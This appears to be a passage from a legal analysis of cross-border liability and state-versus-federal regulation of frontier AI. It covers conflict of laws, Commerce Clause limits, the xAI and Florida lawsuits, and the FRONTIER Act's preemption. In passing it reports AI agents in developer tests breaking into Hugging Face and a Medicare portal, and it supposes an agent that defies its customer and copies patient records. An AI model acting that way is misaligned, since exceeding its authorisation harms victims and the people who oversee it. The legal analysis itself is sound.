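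If the developer's money is in California, a hospital that wins in Germany may still need a California court to enforce the judgment. California courts ordinarily enforce foreign judgments for damages, so the hospital would be better placed than a German regulator trying to collect a fine. The developer could still object that the German court lacked jurisdiction by American standards, and the objection would be stronger if the developer had never done business in Germany. Singer, in *Hobbes & Hanging*, describes the same difficulty between US states. The law of the place of injury traditionally applies, yet suing the defendant there may be unconstitutional if all of its conduct took place elsewhere.

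#### In California

A California court has jurisdiction over a company headquartered in the state, but it can decline to hear a case in favor of a foreign court. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Scandinavian patients and families sued a Californian manufacturer over heart valves implanted in Norway and Sweden, and the California Supreme Court agreed that the cases should be heard in Scandinavia. The developer would cite this decision to have the case heard in Germany, but it would normally have to accept the German court's jurisdiction in return.

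If the case stayed in California, the court would not use section 145. California has its own test for torts, which judges apply separately to each issue:

- Do the two states' laws differ? If they don't, the court applies California law.
- If they do, does each state have an interest in applying its own law to this dispute? If only one does, its law applies.
- If both do, which state's interest would suffer more if the court applied the other's law? That state's law applies.

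The test may end at its first step for carelessness, because both laws require reasonable care. But if German courts required a person to watch such agents continuously and California courts did not, two cases would help the hospital. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), a Nevada casino had served alcohol to Californians who then caused a crash on their way home, and the California Supreme Court applied California's stricter rule to the casino. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, which was legal in Georgia but not in California. The court applied California law, but refused damages for past recordings because the brokers might reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule.

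In both cases the stricter law of the place of harm prevailed over the more lenient law of the place of conduct. But the stricter law was also the court's own, and both businesses had chosen to deal with Californians. The developer would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), where the same court said that a state ordinarily has the predominant interest in regulating conduct within its borders. California law therefore seems more likely to apply, though the developer's German sales would give the hospital a real argument for a stricter German rule.

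Punitive damages are an easier issue. German law doesn't provide for them, but California law can when a defendant has consciously disregarded others' safety. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed in California sued there, and Mexican law would have limited their damages. The court held that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from paying Mexican residents in full. By the same reasoning, Germany would have no interest in protecting a Californian developer from punitive damages.

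A breach of SB 53 could help the hospital's case more in California than in Germany. The hospital can't sue for the statute's penalties, but California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence from the breach of a statute if the breach caused the harm, the harm is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect.

The developer would argue that SB 53 is about catastrophes and that one hospital's outage falls far below its threshold. The hospital would answer that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangers. The developer's reading is closer to the text. Even if the presumption fails, a jury could still hear that the developer had ignored its own framework. The Evidence Code's wording is broad enough to include other states' statutes, so the RAISE Act could also be used, but it has the same threshold for catastrophe.

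### The customer's own claim

The New York customer may also have losses, such as the cost of shutting down its agent and dealing with the hospital. Its contract claim against the developer is much simpler, because both a German and a California court would start with the California clause.

The customer might add a tort claim, for example that the developer carelessly supplied a dangerous model, and the clause may not cover it. Rome II lets businesses choose the law for torts in advance only in a "freely negotiated" agreement, and a provider's standard terms may not qualify. California law could still apply through the exception in Article 4, since the contract can connect the tort more closely with California.

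Both German and California law could apply if the customer paid the hospital and then asked the developer for a share. Under Article 20 of Rome II, German law would determine whether the customer could demand that share, because German law governs the customer's debt to the hospital. But the developer's terms probably limit what it owes the customer, and California law governs those terms. A judge would have to interpret the contract to decide whether the limit covers this kind of payment.

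### Should AI have its own rule?

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and attached a draft. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness. Operators of other systems would have been liable if they were at fault. Article 2 of the draft applied these rules where an AI system had caused harm on EU territory. In fault cases, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would have set the amount of compensation and the time limit for suing.

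Von Hein thinks this would have been a step backwards. The draft relied on the place of damage but left out Rome II's exceptions for common residence and a manifestly closer connection, and it prevented the parties from choosing another law. It also covered only harm inside the EU. If a high-risk system operated in Freiburg caused damage across the border in Basel, the Swiss victim would have had to rely on Rome II. The draft also split a fault claim between EU rules on liability and national rules on compensation, so a judge would have had to work out which national rule best matched the new European type of fault. Von Hein compares the approach to the American *Restatement* of the 1930s, and notes that the Parliament's recitals never mentioned Rome II.

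These criticisms are sound, though some would make no difference to the hospital. It shares no home country with either company and has no contract with them, so a rule without exceptions would give it the same result as Rome II. The exceptions matter more when a German company's agent harms another German company's computers abroad. The Freiburg example is the most serious objection, because a developer's responsibility should not decrease when its system crosses a border it cannot detect.

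Instead of adopting the Parliament's approach, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim who has to prove fault must therefore still rely on national law, so it matters more which country's law applies.

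The new Product Liability Directive, which did pass, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It lets courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory EU or national safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A breach of SB 53 would not trigger that presumption. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A patient hurt during the outage could claim under it, but the hospital could not. The model in the example came out before December 9, 2026, so the old directive would apply unless a later update amounted to a new product.

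Neither proposal contained a choice-of-law rule, and Henckel sees little problem with this. Rome II's connecting factors mostly don't depend on where the AI is, and the hard cases, such as damage to purely digital assets, would be just as hard without AI. The example mostly supports this view, except that the product rule gives a bystander an uncertain answer when the developer has never sold its model in the bystander's country. A short amendment could fix that.

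### The lawsuits of 2026

American states have begun to sue over AI, and their suits largely avoid the choice-of-law question because each attorney general pleads their own state's law. Florida's attorney general relies on Florida law, and each of the eight states that sued on October 14 relies on its own. A judge who hears several such claims together applies each state's statute to that state's claim, rather than looking for the state with the closest connection, so a company could win against one state and lose to another over the same conduct.

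California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so California is suing mainly as the home of the company that ran the agents. The presumption that California statutes don't apply outside the state, which defeated part of the claim in *Sullivan v. Oracle*, should be a smaller obstacle here because OpenAI probably made the relevant decisions in California. New York could presumably also sue as the victim's home state, and California's suit would not prevent that.

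On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, and they can obtain an order to stop a practice or return money, but not damages.

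Choice of law matters again at the remedy stage. An order to stop development would bind these companies wherever they train their models, including in Texas, which has no comparable safety statute. The companies could invoke the *Sullivan* presumption and the federal constitutional limits on remedies that reach into other states.

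## Constitutional limits on a US state's reach

A US state that applies its law to people or conduct elsewhere faces two limits under the federal Constitution. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires the state to have a sufficient connection with the matter. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer from it a second limit, the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars a state from unduly restricting that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Neither limit binds Germany, Ireland or the EU.

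### Due process requires a connection, but not the closest one

*Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981) arose from the death of Ralph Hague, a Wisconsin resident killed in that state when a car hit the motorcycle on which he was a passenger. Neither driver was insured, but Hague's own Allstate policy covered three cars, with $15,000 on each for accidents involving uninsured drivers. His widow moved to Minnesota after the accident and sued there. Minnesota law let her add the three amounts together and collect $45,000, while Allstate argued that Wisconsin law limited her to $15,000.

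In Allstate v. Hague, the Supreme Court let Minnesota apply its own law, although a closest-connection test would almost certainly have led to Wisconsin, where the accident happened and where Hague and both drivers lived. The lead opinion, for four justices, required the state to have significant contacts that gave it an interest in the case, so that choosing its law was "neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair". Three contacts together were enough: Hague had commuted to a job in Minnesota for 15 years, Allstate did business there, and Hague's widow had become a resident before she sued. The three dissenting justices accepted the test but thought these contacts too trivial to meet it.

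In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred Kansas from applying its law to claims unrelated to the state, even though the defendant, Phillips, did a lot of business there. Phillips had held back part of the royalties it owed on natural gas while it waited for federal approval of price increases, and about 28,000 royalty owners brought a class action in Kansas for interest on the late payments. The Kansas courts applied Kansas law to every claim, but more than 99% of the leases and about 97% of the owners had no apparent connection with Kansas apart from the lawsuit. The Supreme Court also repeated that a court may often be free to choose among several states' laws.

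Due process therefore sets a minimum that several states can meet at once. In the hospital example, California could apply its law to the release decision and New York could apply its law to the customer's use of the agent. Texas could probably regulate the training. Delaware's connection would support rules about the company's internal affairs, but would hardly support rules about the agent.

### Beer, cantaloupes and trade between states

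Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts look at a law's effects on trade. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut residents had been crossing the border to buy cheaper beer, so the state required out-of-state brewers to affirm each month that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. A brewer that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts then had to consider its Connecticut affirmation. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it had the practical effect of controlling prices in other states.

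The opinion also contained a much broader principle, that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, whatever its legislature intended. To judge a law's practical effect, a court had to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. For the next three decades, companies used this passage to challenge state laws that had nothing to do with prices.

The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), which held that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Bruce Church grew high-quality cantaloupes in Arizona and trucked them loose to its packing shed in California, 31 miles away. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would show where they came from. This would have required a new packing plant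 costing about $200,000. The Court held that improving the reputation of Arizona fruit did not justify requiring the company to build the plant.

### What the Supreme Court rejected in the pork case

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is now the leading case on both ideas. California had banned the sale of certain pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in. The ban applied wherever the pigs had lived, and because California imports nearly all of its pork, farmers elsewhere would bear most of the expense. According to Midpage's summary, two trade groups estimated that the rule would raise farm-level costs by about 9.2%, but conceded that it did not expressly favor Californian producers.

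The groups relied on *Healy* for an "almost per se" rule against laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. No justice accepted that rule. Justice Gorsuch read *Healy* and similar cases as being about price laws that stopped outside firms from competing. He noted that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere, so the groups' rule would endanger most of them.

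The Court rejected the groups' second argument, that the costs exceeded the benefits, by five votes to four. Three justices thought judges have no means of weighing money against a moral aim such as preventing cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the groups had not alleged a substantial burden. The other four, led by Chief Justice Roberts, would have returned the case to a lower court to examine the burden. In all, six justices believed courts could weigh costs against moral aims, and five believed the alleged burden was substantial, so a company with better evidence of a burden might win.

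In a footnote, the Court left open another possible limit on state laws. It distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which Illinois had claimed power to block a takeover bid even if none of the selling shareholders lived in the state. The Court described the Illinois law as one that directly regulated transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group's memo on state AI regulation, treats this footnote as a possible limit but accepts that out-of-state effects alone do not invalidate a law.

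### Price controls after the pork case

At least one appeals court has since blocked a state law because it controlled conduct in other states. The Minnesota law prohibited generic drug makers from excessively raising prices on drugs sold to consumers in the state. Most makers sell in bulk to national wholesalers, and neither the makers in the case nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that the law would let it penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price charged to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

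In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota's drug-pricing law was probably unconstitutional. It read *Ross* as preserving the older cases on price control, and rejected Minnesota's argument that a law that does not discriminate against outsiders should be presumed valid. It also cited a 2018 decision by another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, against a nearly identical Maryland law. The Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing in August 2025. The order it upheld covers only sales made outside Minnesota, according to Justia's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, so the state can still regulate sales within its borders.

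*Ellison* could matter for AI companies that sell through intermediaries. If a Californian developer licensed its model to an Ohio firm whose app had New York users, a New York law capping the license fee would closely resemble the Minnesota law in *Ellison*. New York's actual frontier law doesn't regulate prices, and it is unclear whether the Eighth Circuit would extend its reasoning to a safety duty imposed on the same sale.

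### xAI's case against Colorado

The first major test involving AI concerned Colorado's SB 24-205, a discrimination law passed in 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by AI use. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters.

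xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six constitutional claims, two of them under the dormant Commerce Clause. The law defined a consumer as any Colorado resident and did not require the resident to be in Colorado. xAI gives the example of a Coloradan who visits a health care company's office in another state. If the company uses Grok in a decision about that patient, xAI could be liable under Colorado law, although it built Grok in California and sold it to a company based outside Colorado.

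This strong example resembles *Shutts*, where doing business in Kansas did not entitle the state to regulate unrelated leases elsewhere. xAI also cites a 2022 Eighth Circuit decision against a Minnesota law on precious-metal dealers that covered sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. The decision predates *Ross* and does not bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different circuit.

The argument also has weaknesses. The law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledges that it has customers and many registered users there, so it is hard to say the company has no connection to the state. xAI complains that it could be liable even for unforeseeable discrimination, but the duty it quotes covers only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. A court might also read the statute narrowly, or block it only for decisions made outside Colorado, as in *Ellison*.

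xAI's balancing claim describes an expensive burden and an uncertain benefit. The company says it might have to retrain Grok and change it nationwide, while the legislature made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination and other laws already prohibited it. The complaint quotes Governor Polis, who signed the law but worried that a "patchwork" of state rules would hamper innovation.

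#### The federal government joins on a different ground

On April 24 the United States joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, a December 2025 executive order had told the Justice Department to bring such challenges, including under the dormant Commerce Clause. But the department argued only that Colorado's law violated equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

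This choice has a procedural explanation. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government has an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, and the judge relied on that right in allowing it to intervene. The choice may therefore reveal little about what the department thinks of the interstate argument.

#### The stay and the new law

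Three days later, a magistrate judge put the case on hold with the agreement of all sides. The order, which appears in the docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Colorado from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

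Governor Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, replacing Colorado's earlier AI law before it had taken effect. The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and applies only to automated tools used in important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its main requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit delays it.

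xAI need not file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules under the new act. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for those rules, so a request could come as late as January 29. The docket's latest entry, as of mid-November 2026, was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

The court has therefore not decided how far a state's law may follow its residents into other states. xAI may amend its complaint to challenge the new act, or it may find the act tolerable and stop litigating. Even a ruling for xAI might rest on free speech or equal protection and leave the interstate question open. Courts also have not decided whether the footnote in *Ross* protects a company with some customers in the regulating state, or what evidence would prove an excessive burden on AI development.

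### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Due process is unlikely to be a problem for the three frontier laws in ordinary cases. California can regulate a developer whose managers work there, and New York and Illinois can regulate one that sells access to their residents. Those are stronger contacts than Minnesota had in *Hague*. New York would have more difficulty regulating a developer that had no staff, servers or customers in the state, but whose AI agent hacked a hospital in Albany. The injury might justify applying New York law to the hospital's claim for damages, but it would be a much weaker basis for penalizing the developer for not having filed a disclosure statement in New York beforehand.

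The three laws also avoid the clearest Commerce Clause problems. None regulates prices. Vanderbilt Law School's blog concludes that the main state AI laws do not discriminate against outside businesses, which leaves undue burden as the main dispute. New York's exemption for in-state universities could be discriminatory, because a university in Ohio gets no such protection. This is a minor problem, since a university is unlikely to train a model of this size and a court could deal with the exemption without striking down the rest of the act.

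The burden looks small because a company can use one safety framework and much the same incident report in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that states enacted modest proposals that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A court is unlikely to find it clearly excessive to require a company to publish a version of a document it already writes. xAI's complaint about missing legislative findings would not help against California's SB 53, which includes findings on why the state needs the information.

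Some duties reach work done in other states. A framework written for New York describes training in Texas, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor may have to examine records in California. But in *Ross* the Court let California ban the sale of pork because of how farmers in other states had kept their pigs, and requiring a company to describe its methods is milder. California's requirement to summarize internal use would be harder to defend if it covered a French developer's Paris office, but a court would probably decide that case on the presumption against applying the state's statutes elsewhere, before reaching the constitutional question.

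Disclosure laws may be more vulnerable under the First Amendment, because they compel companies to speak. xAI has challenged a separate California law that requires developers to disclose what training data they used. A judge refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The First Amendment argument does not depend on where the developer is, so it would apply equally to a company that did all of its work in California.

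### A single training run for fifty states

Developers' best argument is that training produces one model for the whole country. If Colorado requires a change to the training and Texas forbids it, a company cannot satisfy both with the same weights and would have to train a second version or leave one state's market. Each new conflicting law would make this worse. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in AI companies, argues that some state proposals leave developers few options and impose out-of-state costs that far exceed the local benefits. The advice in *Healy* to consider the effect of many states passing similar laws supports this concern.

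In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court blocked a New York law that restricted sexual material online to protect minors. The court reasoned that website owners could not tell which visitors were New Yorkers, so they would have had to follow New York's rule for everyone.

The states' best reply is that online companies can now treat users differently by location. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that companies already adjust their products to different privacy and consumer laws. It relies partly on a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed. That was a free speech case, so it supports the point only indirectly. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*,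 a Texas Law Review essay, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in.

Whether that reply works depends on what the state requires. A developer that knows a user is in Colorado can add a notice, filter an answer or turn off a feature, but it cannot give that user a differently trained model unless it has made one. Knowing where users are does not help once a developer publishes its weights, because anyone can copy them across a state line, so the facts the judge relied on in *Pataki* still hold for published models.

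The following table applies this distinction to several duties. The last four rows are not requirements of the three frontier laws.

| Duty | What changes outside the state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Very little, since one document can serve every state | Valid |
| Report an incident | The developer sends another copy of a report | Valid |
| Hire an independent auditor | Auditors examine work done elsewhere | Probably valid |
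| Filter answers for users in the state | Little, if the service can locate its users | Probably valid |
| Sell only models trained in a prescribed way | The training itself, unless the developer makes a second version or leaves the state | Uncertain |
| Publish no weights that people in the state can download | Publication everywhere | Uncertain, leaning invalid |
| Stop developing new models anywhere | All development | Probably invalid |

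The rule on training is uncertain because the pork producers faced much the same choice and lost. They could change how they raised all their pigs, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. A developer could argue that a second frontier training run costs far more than housing some pigs separately. The state could answer that a cheaper round of further training might be enough, or that preventing mass casualties is more urgent than preventing cruelty to pigs. A court would need evidence on both points, which is the kind of inquiry Chief Justice Roberts's group wanted.

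### When one state asks for development to stop elsewhere

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state judge for a temporary order that would go much further than any of the three statutes. According to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*, the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes it as a pause until additional safety measures are in place. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, the OpenAI companies are in San Francisco and their product is used throughout Florida.

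Florida has enough contact to apply its consumer law to what OpenAI sells to Floridians, but using that law to halt research in San Francisco and training in Texas would be much harder to justify. *Shutts* suggests that a company's business in a state does not give that state authority over the company's unrelated activities elsewhere. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that Utah could not punish an insurer for out-of-state conduct that may have been lawful where it occurred. Florida could distinguish *State Farm* because it is seeking to prevent future harm rather than to punish, but its order would still decide what companies may do in California and Texas.

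A narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until it added the guardrails. That would resemble California's pork law, and OpenAI could comply by withholding the models from Florida. Florida's best objection is that a sales ban would not protect its residents from models still in development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were taking part in OpenAI's tests, and a similar test could damage a hospital in Miami even if no one in Florida could buy the model.

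That gives Florida a legitimate interest, but every other state has the same one. If each could halt development nationwide, the most cautious state would set the rule for all fifty. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a general principle against states blocking a national technology in this way. Frazier argues that the principle is implicit in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions, but concedes that it has had no name until now. A judge could refuse Florida's request under the existing cases without adopting Frazier's principle.

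California is better placed than Florida to seek such an order because OpenAI's managers and many of its researchers work there. An order directed at their decisions would regulate conduct inside the state, even if it left processors in Texas idle. OpenAI could still argue that the burden on the rest of the country was clearly excessive, and a court would have to weigh that burden against the danger of letting development continue.

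## Ways to put one regulator in charge

The Constitution leaves several US states free to regulate the same developer, and international law does not rank the countries that may do so. One regulator will be in charge only if legislatures or governments arrange it. Congress could displace the state laws, a state could accept compliance with another government's standard, or other states could defer to the developer's home state. These options give authority to different officials and protect the German hospital to different degrees.

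### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also list the state laws it wants to displace. A president acting alone cannot do this, because an executive order directs federal officials and affects state law only as far as an existing statute allows.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, signed December 11, 2025), therefore relies mostly on pressure. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny the listed states part of a federal broadband fund, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their grants. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would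 preempt conflicting state laws. That comes closest to real preemption, but the commission would need statutory power over AI developers, and it is doubtful that it has any.

Despite the pressure, states were increasingly passing AI laws six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. In the example, the order changes nothing, and California's SB 53 still binds the developer.

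The order also asked presidential advisers to draft legislation, which was to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations, which would leave AI development to the federal government on the ground that it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress followed this advice, California would lose its authority over the developer's release decision, and no federal regulator would have equivalent authority. Texas would keep its authority over the data center's land and buildings, but that has little to do with what the model can do.

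#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also want a national rule, but one backed by a regulator. AI's risks "don't stop at state lines", they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Critics objected that it set a federal ceiling on protection. The sponsors rewrote the bill, limiting preemption to catastrophic risk, and introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft.

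The bill borrows much from the states, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. Those that had spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. If that organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

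State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and to sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's attorney general could therefore still sue the developer, but for violating federal duties.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preempts state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that the obligations in SB 53, which is already in force, are not new. A court would probably read the section as covering existing laws, since the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and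 Illinois laws as targets and a ban on *enforcing* laws makes little sense otherwise. But the summary is not part of the statute, and the drafters could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

The section also has two gaps that seem more serious. Its list of subjects, which includes disclosures, audits and reports, does not clearly cover a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature first passed. Another clause preserves state rules for businesses that use AI, provided those rules put no obligations on developers about training or release. This suggests that the sponsors wanted to displace such obligations, but section 9(b) doesn't say so. To escape the ban, a developer would have to persuade a court that it conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole. The bill would therefore clearly displace mild duties that developers can meet with one document, but it might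 not displace duties that could force them out of a state.

The other gap concerns smaller models. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. If a more efficient training method produced a dangerous model using only 5 × 10^25 operations, its developer would owe no duties under the bill, and no state could require a safety framework or an incident report. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so Congress would have to act again.

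#### The hospital under the bill

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the states' in one respect, because it covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. If the agent defied the customer's instructions and copied patient records, the developer might have to report to Commerce, though it would owe no report to California, New York or Illinois. Under the same wording, the developer would probably have had to report the Medicare breach to the federal government if the model was large enough, but the bill would not have required a report to Australia.

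Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, sale or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on new findings, and disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model too. Since the bill keeps the states' threshold for a catastrophe, an outage at one hospital would justify an order only if it was evidence that the agent could do much worse. To the sponsors' credit, the victims need not be American, but no foreign government could demand an order.

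The hospital could still sue for carelessness, because the bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place. In California, it might no longer be able to argue that the developer's breach of SB 53 was itself evidence of carelessness, and would point to the developer's federal framework instead.

#### A ceiling or a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. This proposal would let stricter state laws survive. Lawyers call that a federal floor, whereas the July bill sets a ceiling. The table applies both proposals to rules from the example. The second column is partly a prediction, since much depends on how the final text defines "stricter".

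| State rule | July bill, section 9(b) | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety framework | No longer applies | Applies where stricter than the federal duty |
| New York's 72-hour incident report | No longer applies | Applies if the federal deadline is longer |
| Illinois's annual audit | No longer applies | Applies where stricter than the federal audit |
| New York's disclosure statement (owners, offices and contacts) | Probably still applies | Probably still applies |
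| A state ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Unclear | Probably applies |
| The hospital's claim for carelessness | Still applies | Still applies |

A floor would give developers less than they want, because they would still have several regulators. But the present state duties are compatible, so the extra cost is mostly paperwork and legal advice. A ceiling would save that cost but make everyone depend on Congress to keep the rules up to date, and the dangers change faster than statutes do. The floor looks better as long as states ask for documents and reports. If several states began to prescribe contradictory training methods, the case for a ceiling on that subject would be much stronger. The July bill takes nearly the opposite approach.

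Congress had passed no statute preempting state AI safety laws by late November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later action as of early September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

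### Substituted compliance

States can also reduce duplication while keeping their own laws. Under substituted compliance, a state treats a company that meets another government's standard as having met the state's own. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, already lets some foreign dealers in swaps (a type of financial contract) follow their home country's rules where it has found those rules comparable.

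SB 53 lets developers meet California's incident-reporting rule by following a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Because guidance can qualify, the office need not wait for Congress to pass a law. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with California's reporting rule if it does so and breaks California law if it doesn't. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

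New York and Illinois have similar clauses, each with an added condition. New York requires its own copy of each report at the same time, while California's clause accepts a federal standard even if the state receives no reports. Illinois, the only one of the three states that requires audits, adds a condition about them. A federal standard with no independent audit is therefore unlikely to satisfy Illinois, even if its reporting rules match.

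Under these clauses, the federal government could set the working standard, but each state could still accept it, reject it or sue over a breach. In the example, a single federal report could satisfy the developer's reporting duties in all three states if New York also received a copy. The developer would still have to give California its framework and its summaries of internal use, because the California clause covers only incident reporting. It would also have to send the EU a separate report. The three clauses apply only to federal standards, so California would need a new law to recognize the EU code, as OpenAI has requested.

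California could reasonably accept EU incident reports in place of its own. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, so a report that met its requirements would usually contain everything California requires. If the EU accepted California's reports instead, it would not learn of many incidents that its own rules cover. Substituted compliance works easily when the stricter government's standard replaces the laxer one's, but the laxer government has to accept that officials elsewhere wrote the rules it applies in practice.

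The clauses would also work well with a federal floor, though they would have no purpose under a federal ceiling. With a floor, a developer could follow the federal standard and rely on each state's designation, without asking a court to decide, rule by rule, whether the federal or state rule was stricter.

### Home-state control

A third design gives one state the lead, and the others rely on its supervision. The EU's member states gave the European Commission exclusive power over general-purpose AI models, so no member state leads, although the EU is often cited as an example of this design. The Commission can ask a provider for information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The EU could replace 27 possible supervisors with one because its member states share a legislature and a court that can overrule them. For a model that California also regulates,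 the EU is still a second regulator.

#### Lead authorities in data protection

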